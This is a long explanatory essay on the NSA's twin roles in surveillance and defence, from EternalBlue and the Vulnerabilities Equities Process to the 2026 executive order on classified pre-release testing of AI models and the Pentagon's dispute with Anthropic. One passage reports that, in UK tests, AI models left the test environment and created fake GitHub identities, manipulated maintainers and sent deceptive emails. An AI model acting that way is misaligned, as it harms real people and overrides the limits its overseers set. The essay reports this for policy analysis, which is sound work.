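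In October 2015, the European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, an agreement that more than 4,000 companies had relied on. The court held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. Safe Harbour's replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted until July 2020, when the same court found that surveillance under Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in court.

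Many companies turned to standard contracts, but these were not legally safe either. In May 2023 the Irish data protection regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion for transfers made under them. By then President Biden had ordered new limits on surveillance and set up a body to hear complaints from Europeans. A third agreement followed in July 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025.

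American officials had some reason to find this unfair. GCHQ had helped run MUSCULAR while Britain was still a member of the European Union, and EU law largely leaves national security to the member states. But the rulings, unlike the companies' complaints alone, forced two American administrations to negotiate over surveillance so that American firms could keep doing business in Europe.

### Encryption by default

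Landau notes that Yahoo and Microsoft did not follow Google's 2010 example until the news stories of October 2013. Few customers had been asking for strong security before then. Over the following months, the large firms encrypted the links between their data centres, which closed the gap that MUSCULAR had used.

Encrypting the cables did not affect PRISM, because Google still had the keys to its users' mail and still had to obey legal orders. In practice, the encryption pushed the NSA back towards PRISM, which a court supervised. A company can protect messages from legal orders only if it has no key itself, as WhatsApp had arranged for all its users by 2016. This second kind of encryption alarmed the FBI and led to the dispute over a "front door".

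In April 2016 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that the leaks had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by seven years, according to an NSA estimate. He regretted this. The agency had a motive to exaggerate the damage, but the estimate implies that exposure of its own conduct did more to secure private communications than much of its advice had. The encryption also protected people from thieves and other governments.

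### What the defenders contributed

The NSA's advice was still useful. Landau traces the change to the mid-1990s, when the agency's defensive directorate began to help private networks instead of delaying their use of encryption. At a standards meeting in 1995, employees of RSA Data Security were casting doubt on elliptic-curve cryptography, a competing method. An NSA representative left the room to make a phone call, then came back and settled the argument by announcing that the agency considered elliptic curves secure enough for all American government agencies, including the Federal Reserve.

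In June 2003 the NSA approved AES, the cipher that replaced DES, for protecting classified information in products the agency had certified. In 2005 it published Suite B, a set of public algorithms that anyone could use to exchange keys and to sign and encrypt messages. Dickie George, by then the technical director of the defensive directorate, told Landau in 2010 that police and fire services needed secure radios that they could buy "at the mall". The agency accepted that criminals could buy them there too.

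The NSA had practical reasons to help. The armed forces were buying more commercial equipment, and it had to be secure. They were also fighting alongside temporary allies, who needed secure radios that would not reveal American secrets. These reasons make the help more credible, because the NSA would have weakened its own side's communications by recommending bad algorithms.

Landau thinks it unlikely that the defensive work was a decoy for the surveillance. She argues that the agency's hacking tools appear to have been for selected targets, while the protections it recommended could benefit everyone. This argument holds for the hacking tools but not for MUSCULAR, which copied entire flows of data. She also admits that the defenders damaged their own reputation. The NSA employee who co-wrote Extended Random, the proposal that would have made Dual EC easier to exploit, was a senior official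 on the defensive side.

### The Windows flaw of 2020

The best piece of evidence that the NSA defends American technology firms is its report of a flaw to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on 14 January 2020. This was the first such report for which the agency took public credit.

The flaw concerned certificates, the digital documents used to authenticate websites and software. Windows keeps a list of authorities whose signatures it trusts. An authority that uses elliptic curves starts from an agreed point G on the curve, chooses a secret number d, and publishes the point K = dG as its public key. Finding d from K and G is not feasible.

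When Windows checked a certificate, it compared K with its list but did not properly check the starting point, G. An attacker could declare that the starting point was K. The secret number was then 1, since 1 × K = K, and the attacker could sign anything in the authority's name. Windows would accept a fake banking website or a malicious program as genuine.

An intelligence agency could have made extensive use of this flaw. But anyone else who found it could have exploited it just as easily, without a special computer or secret information, and American government offices ran Windows too. Under the NSA's own "nobody but us" test, the flaw had to be fixed. The case shows that the NSA sometimes applies that test properly, though this was an easy case to decide.

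The NSA also reported five critical flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, in 2021. In 2022 it claimed to have told vendors about dozens of flaws they did not know of (announcement reprinted in SatNews, 2022).

### The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

Much of this work now goes through the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which shares intelligence about hackers with military contractors and the companies that supply their technology. The centre had more than 1,300 partners, up from one four years earlier, according to the latest annual review with figures for the whole centre (NSA, 2024). Partners and NSA analysts exchanged information roughly 35,000 times that year.

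Smaller contractors can also get free services, including one that blocks connections to known malicious internet addresses and another that looks for weaknesses in the parts of a company's network exposed to the internet. According to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, partners have no duty to report break-ins to the centre, although their military contracts may require them to report elsewhere.

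The most informative results come from a service that automatically attacks a company's network to find its weak points. Defense One (2025) reported that about 200 contractors had used it by August 2025. It found over 50,000 vulnerabilities, about 250 per company, and the companies soon dealt with more than 70% of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* reported plans to extend the service to 1,000 contractors that year.

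It is less clear how much of the protection depends on the NSA's secret knowledge. By November 2024 the blocking service had stopped four billion suspicious connections, but the agency's own warnings accounted for only about 140 million of them, or 3.5% (NSA's *National Security Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2024)). A commercial service might have stopped most of the others. For one group of more than 20 suppliers to American forces in Europe, however, NSA information accounted for 3.2 million of 3.4 million blocked threats. The agency seems to add the most protection for companies that foreign states watch closely.

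By 2024, only 1,000 of the more than 100,000 companies in the defence industry had enrolled in the centre's free services. All these figures measure the centre's activity, so they don't measure how many break-ins it prevented.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA program that exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. An attacker could send a series of specially constructed messages that made the target computer write data outside the memory set aside for it, and could then run any program on that computer. The user did not have to click on anything. Former officials told *The Washington Post* that the agency used EternalBlue for more than five years and that it produced extraordinary intelligence. They also said that some of them had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret.

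Then the agency lost control of it.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a fix, after a warning from the NSA |
| 14 April | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads around the world |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine |

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom, and used EternalBlue to copy itself to other machines. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted 80 of the 236 hospital trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The British government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

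NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its victims could not recover their files even if they paid. Russian military intelligence released it through an update to Ukrainian tax software. It crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among many others, and the White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

The NSA does not deserve all the blame for this. Microsoft had released a fix 59 days before WannaCry, and anyone who had installed it was safe from that attack. NotPetya could also spread by stealing passwords, so it reached machines that had the fix. But if the NSA had reported the flaw when it first used it, companies would have had five years instead of two months to install the fix, and most would have replaced many of the vulnerable computers in that time anyway.

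The thieves may not have been the first outsiders to benefit. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of related NSA tools in March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them after observing an NSA attack. Unlike codebreaking, which can be done without the victim noticing, sending an exploit to an enemy's computer gives the enemy a copy of it.

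### Who decides which flaws to keep

Since 2010 the American government has had a formal procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It remained classified until 2014, when Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in the encryption software that many websites used. The government denied this and revealed the process to support its denial. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how it works under the original charter:

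1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the software's maker sends a description to the secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies disagree, the members of a review board vote.
4. If they choose disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to carry it out. If they choose secrecy, the board reconsiders every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign state are using the flaw.

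The board includes the NSA, the CIA, the military's Cyber Command, and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. The NSA also runs its secretariat. A revised charter in 2017 put the National Security Council in charge and called for disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

Until 2014 the process barely operated. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it held, and it did so internally. If the former officials are right about the dates, the agency began using EternalBlue in those years. It is not publicly known whether the board ever considered EternalBlue.

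The government has long said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws that go through the process, without saying how many that is. It first gave a number in the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Ten of them had also been through the process in earlier years, so the board had voted to keep them then.

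That detail weakens the 90% figure, because a flaw that the government exploits for five years and then reports counts as a disclosure. EternalBlue could have counted as one. The page does not include how many flaws the government kept or how long it had held the ten. It also omits how many of the 39 the vendors fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

An agency does not have to submit a flaw to the board for review if it bought the flaw under a confidentiality agreement or got it from a foreign government under a similar arrangement. Sellers insist on confidentiality when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that several buyers may already have, for which "nobody but us" is least likely to be true.

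Every voting member of the board works for the government, and civil liberties groups have complained that nobody represents the public. An aide to Senator Wyden told Zero Day that the public also cannot see how often the agencies that attack outvote those that defend. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that the board can estimate the risk at all. Even Microsoft struggles to find out which medical devices or cash machines contain its vulnerable code.

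Whether an agency should keep a flaw secret depends largely on how likely someone else is to find it. A 2017 RAND study estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws each year, which gives a flaw a 25% chance of discovery within five years. Another study from the same year, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, put the annual rate at 15% or more, which raises the five-year chance to at least 56%. RAND used a small collection of real exploits, while the other study used public records of flaws in browsers and phones, which may not be the kind that agencies keep.

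Both estimates come from a time when people did most of the searching for flaws. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that AI may find and expose many of the flaws that agencies now hold. If the rate of discovery rose to 50% a year, a flaw would have only a 3% chance of staying secret for five years, and keeping it would rarely be worth the risk. A new federal clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the repairs, but experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government had promised too much. Daniel wants the equities process itself to change. The White House could change it without Congress, because everything except the reporting requirement is policy rather than law. But it could also change the process to keep more flaws secret. After President Trump returned to office,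 Jason Healey of Columbia University warned that the government might start keeping flaws by default.

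## NSA testing of AI models before release

When the NSA finds a flaw in Windows, it has to decide whether to tell Microsoft. By the spring of 2026, AI models could find such flaws too, and their developers wanted to sell the models to the public. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models are dangerously good at hacking and invited AI labs to let the government test those models before release. Labs may decline, but the tests and the programme's rules are secret, and the government has other ways to pressure a lab.

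### Ties before the order

In September 2023 Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced an Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The center would bring together the agency's work on threats to AI and help military suppliers get more secure AI systems, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*. Nakasone left the NSA in February 2024. That June OpenAI appointed him to its board, and he joined its safety and security committee.

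Edward Snowden responded to Nakasone's appointment at OpenAI by telling people never to trust the company. The appointment had an obvious benefit, since a former NSA director knows how foreign spies steal from companies. No public evidence shows that Nakasone changed any decision at OpenAI to suit the NSA, so the appointment alone does not amount to capture by the agency. However, it gave people who already distrusted the NSA a reason to distrust OpenAI.

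Government testing of unreleased models began at a civilian body, the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that later became CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in August 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

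Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. When a model refuses to write an attack, testers learn little about whether it could write one. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed tests in classified facilities. The NSA could therefore have contributed its knowledge without being in charge.

### From Mythos to a shortened order

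Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because the model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Until then, the Trump administration had mostly opposed AI regulation, and it had rescinded President Biden's order on AI safety on its first day in office. In May, according to Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026), officials were planning a new order under which the NSA might run classified tests of AI models.

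The draft gave the government 90 days with each model. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it hours beforehand. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, reports that calls from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders prompted the cancellation. The loudest objection was that reviews would slow American labs in the race with China. Some critics also worried that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system. Twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit. The shorter period had ended Sacks's opposition, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

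In this case, the industry influenced the government. The agencies lost two-thirds of their testing time because people with access to the president objected. Whether that was regulatory capture or good advice depends on how long a proper test takes, and the government has published nothing that would help outsiders judge.

### What the order provides

The text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its main steps are:

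| Step | Who acts | Can a developer decline? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create a classified test of hacking ability and set a threshold | The Treasury, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency, consulting others | No |
| Decide which models are "covered frontier models" | The NSA's director, consulting other officials | No |
| Give the government access for up to 30 days | The developer | Yes |
| Choose "trusted partners" for early access | The developer and the government together | Yes |
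| Find software flaws and coordinate repairs through a clearinghouse | The Treasury, with the NSA, other agencies and companies | Yes |

A covered frontier model is one whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold. The order does not describe the threshold or the test, and officials share results with developers only "as appropriate", so a lab may not learn why its model qualified. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that the NSA decides which models qualify "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", but acknowledged that a developer could still refuse to hand over its model (Breaking Defense, 2026).

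The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. For example, a lab that wants banks and software makers to have its model on 1 October could give the government access from 1 September. The public release might come on 2 October, in the spring, or never. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that many press reports wrongly described a 30-day review before public release.

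The trusted partners are supposed to use their early access to protect critical infrastructure, but the order has no criteria for choosing the partners. A separate provision directs the cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The clearinghouse was due by 2 July. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, check that they are real, and decide which repairs should come first. Companies that run similar models on the same software will often find the same flaws, so somebody has to sort the reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

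Under the last clause of the order's section on frontier models, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. The clause does not limit the government's other powers, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used ten days later to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Under another clause, the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a lab that felt coerced could not sue on the grounds that the process was promised to be voluntary.

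### OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6

In late June, before the framework for such requests existed, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners the government had approved. This was the first time an American AI company had received such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

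OpenAI's own assessment was less alarming. The company reported in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that the most powerful version had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not built a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also admitted that tests cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI agreed to the limit but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders.

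CAISI did further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)), 13 days after the preview began.

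The official was right about the law, but the request did change what OpenAI did. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had planned an open launch. He posted this two weeks after the government forced his main competitor to withdraw its models. The forced withdrawal must have made the request harder to refuse, though OpenAI had already been discussing the release with officials before it happened.

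The 13-day delay was short, and outsiders cannot tell what it achieved. Earlier in June, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. The reports do not mention the NSA requesting the delay or running the tests, so the case is better evidence about the government's general approach than about the agency.

### The August framework

The order required a framework for the voluntary programme by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official told CBS News that the framework was finished (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The next day officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies that took part in the process would see the details.

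The most detailed account comes from Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, which draws on other reports and a person familiar with the briefing:

- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition.
- Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch.
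- Officials from several agencies run the review together.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own staff have only limited use of it.
- Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are outside the programme.

Testing a nearly finished model shows officials what users will get, but by then the developer's staff may have been using it for months. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model was involved when the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A review just before launch would come too late to prevent such an accident.

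The exclusion of open-weight models leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The NSA can still download such a model on the day of its release and test it like anyone else, so it loses only the head start. The exclusion also suits the government's goal of spreading American open models, which the national cyber director described in Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Small developers disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid the reviews, but customers may prefer a closed model that seems to have government approval.

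Twenty-eight organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. In their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

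In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Clayton oversees the NSA. On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei 2026) reported that the agency was checking unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slowing them.

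### "All the models"

On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an audience in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. He did not name any company or say whether the agency had tested an unreleased model. DiMolfetta notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it for security.

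The NSA already has a use for such models. DiMolfetta cites a *New York Times* report that the agency was trying out Mythos on the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute.

Testing models before release puts the NSA's two missions, defence and interception, into the same programme. The agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to be dangerous, and it wants those models for its own hacking. If its staff use an unreleased model to find a flaw in Windows, the government's existing procedure for such flaws should apply, but the executive order adds no duty to report what the agency finds during the 30 days. A developer that hands over its model to help defenders cannot be sure it isn't also helping the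 NSA intercept communications.

That may not trouble every developer, since many want to sell to the military and the intelligence agencies, and the labs can expect something in return for access to their models. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president also told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum gave the NSA's AI Security Center a part in helping companies protect their data centres and AI systems.

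### The case for the NSA

VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models. Much evidence supports this. The NSA employs many of the country's best codebreakers and hackers, while the obvious civilian alternative, the federal cybersecurity agency, has shrunk. The Brennan Center reports that the administration cut that agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The administration also proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. The NSA avoided cuts on that scale, though it lost much of its leadership in a political purge in 2025.

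The NSA also has intelligence that it cannot share with civilian testers. Whether a model is dangerous depends partly on what attackers can already do. If Chinese hackers have a method for breaking into a certain kind of router, a model that rediscovers it doesn't help them, though it might help a criminal gang a great deal. An agency that watches those hackers can judge the added danger better than a tester who has only the model.

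Testing models before release also gives software makers time to fix security flaws. In a summary, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the benefit as an "early look" at powerful models. If officials learn that a model can break into a common email server, the server's maker can prepare a fix before criminals get the model. Even Tillipman, a critic of the order, accepts that the test questions should stay secret, because developers could train their models to do well on published ones.

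Thirty days is a short time to write and install security fixes. WannaCry spread around the world about two months after Microsoft released a fix. Early access lets a software maker write the fix in time, but hospitals and small firms may take much longer to install it. The order also does not specify what happens if the government and the developer still disagree after 30 days. The developer could release the model anyway, but it would know that the government might retaliate.

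### One agency sets the threshold and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the test is badly designed, nobody outside the process has the expertise to notice. The order requires the director to consult other officials, and the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency share the work of designing the test. But the order lets none of them overrule the director, and they all work for the same president.

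The federation proposes that government-funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the tests. These centres have secure buildings and experienced staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the AI labs. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. This would probably catch technical mistakes. It would protect less against pressure from the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would be easier to do and would not reveal anything about the tests.

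Secrecy could matter more as agencies begin to buy according to the results. Tillipman expects government purchasing to make the programme compulsory in practice. An official choosing between two AI products may prefer the one whose developer took part in the testing. Competitors then have to take part too, and after a few years the preference can become a condition of the contract. Contractors pass such conditions on to their suppliers, so a lab that never deals with the government directly may still have to meet them.

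FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud services, is a precedent. It began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and eventually became law. But companies could read FedRAMP's requirements, whereas a firm that lost a contract because of the NSA's test might be able to challenge the purchasing decision without seeing the standard behind it.

### Who gains from early access

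Just Security argues that the large labs welcomed the order because it protects their position. The order requires officials to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers" and mentions no one else. The labs then help choose the trusted partners. Since the order sets no time limit on early access, a lab and the government could restrict a model to those partners indefinitely. Smaller firms would have to seek officials' favour to join them. The White House's invitation list for the August briefing supports part of this argument.

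GPT-5.6 is evidence against the more extreme version. The restricted period lasted less than two weeks, OpenAI complained about it in public, and the company had a strong commercial reason to end it, since a lab earns more from millions of customers than from 20. Developers also spend heavily on each model and face competitors, including Chinese ones, that release theirs freely. Indefinite restriction is therefore unlikely while those competitors are close behind. A few weeks' advantage is more likely, and could still be worth a lot to a bank or security firm on the list.

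The Center for American Progress is more worried about political favouritism. In one of its hypothetical examples, the administration secretly names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. In another, the president delays one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. The centre acknowledges that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and it has argued that a president may need to act against a dangerous model.

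The White House responds that companies decide for themselves and the order forbids nothing. That would be easier to accept if outsiders could read the framework and the list of partners. The White House could name the partners and still keep the tests secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" in Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Senators argued in a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) that clear standards would strengthen national security by giving people reasons to build and use trusted American models.

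Someone could also steal what the labs hand over. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers. The NSA failed to protect its hacking tool EternalBlue, and a copied model would be at least as useful to a rival.

### Civilian testers in Washington and London

Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill to give a civilian body oversight of advanced models, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Tillipman suggests how civilian and security agencies could share the work. CAISI would publish a common testing method, accredited outside assessors would run many of the tests, and the NSA would supply its knowledge of threats in a secret annex.

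CAISI would need more money and a basis in law to do this, as Tillipman acknowledges. It was also never very open. Its early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public access to test results, according to the Congressional Research Service. CAISI did publish some of its findings, but about a week after Trump signed the order, officials reportedly told it to stop while they put the order into effect. A civilian agency can evidently be silenced too, but in this case Senator Ted Budd knew enough to ask the White House about it in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd (2026)).

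Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 outside GCHQ, has continued to publish results that embarrass developers and the institute itself. According to Nolan, it reported that during its hacking tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate the people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails.

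The institute was partly to blame, because it had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It acknowledged this and said its researchers did not fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets. Other testers could learn from the mistake, and customers learned something about both models that a classified score would not have shown them. The institute is now building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier.

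## The supply-chain designation and export controls against Anthropic

OpenAI could have refused the government's request to limit GPT-5.6, but Anthropic had already faced two orders that it could resist only in court. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, used Anthropic's models, and parts of the agency lost access in June.

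### Two limits on use

The most detailed record of the contract dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

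Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for its other customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive hacking and some kinds of intelligence collection, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce them.

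In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI made it possible to analyse so much information about Americans, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. Claude might also collect more about Americans than its user intended. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons that kill without human control, given how serious a mistake would be.

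The Pentagon's main objection was that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would ever hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to its limits, but that officers would have had to call the company for permission in real time. If so, the offer would have been of little use in a fast-moving operation.

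Michael was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor how the military had used Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and before the designation Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

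Both sides had a reasonable position. A government should not need a company's permission during an operation, and a company may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers dangerous. Such disputes usually end with the customer buying from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### From an ultimatum to a designation

At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that national security depends on it.

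Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later abandoned this broader ban in court, and it has no legal effect, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*.

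The paperwork came after the posts. Michael's four-page memorandum on the risk is dated 2 March, one business day later, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI had announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He had just lost a large customer to a competitor, so his judgement should be treated with some caution. But some of OpenAI's own employees, along with others from Google, filed in a personal capacity a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

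### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that define a supply chain risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252, a 2010 defence procurement law | Section 4713, from a 2018 supply chain security law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | The same acts, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
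| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could sabotage anything it had already delivered. Once the Pentagon or a contractor installs a copy of Claude, that copy does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read the questions put to it. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. On 17 March Michael had told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. He dropped that claim a week later, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

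The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Any developer could tamper with its next model, so only the Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart. In his memorandum, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for that distrust. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

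In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas and one colleague read the 2018 law to mean that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Katsas wrote. He accepted that Anthropic might be unable to switch off a delivered model, but thought this did not settle the matter because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A military that wants current AI therefore has to keep relying on the developer. This is the best argument for the designation, although it applies equally to OpenAI or Google.

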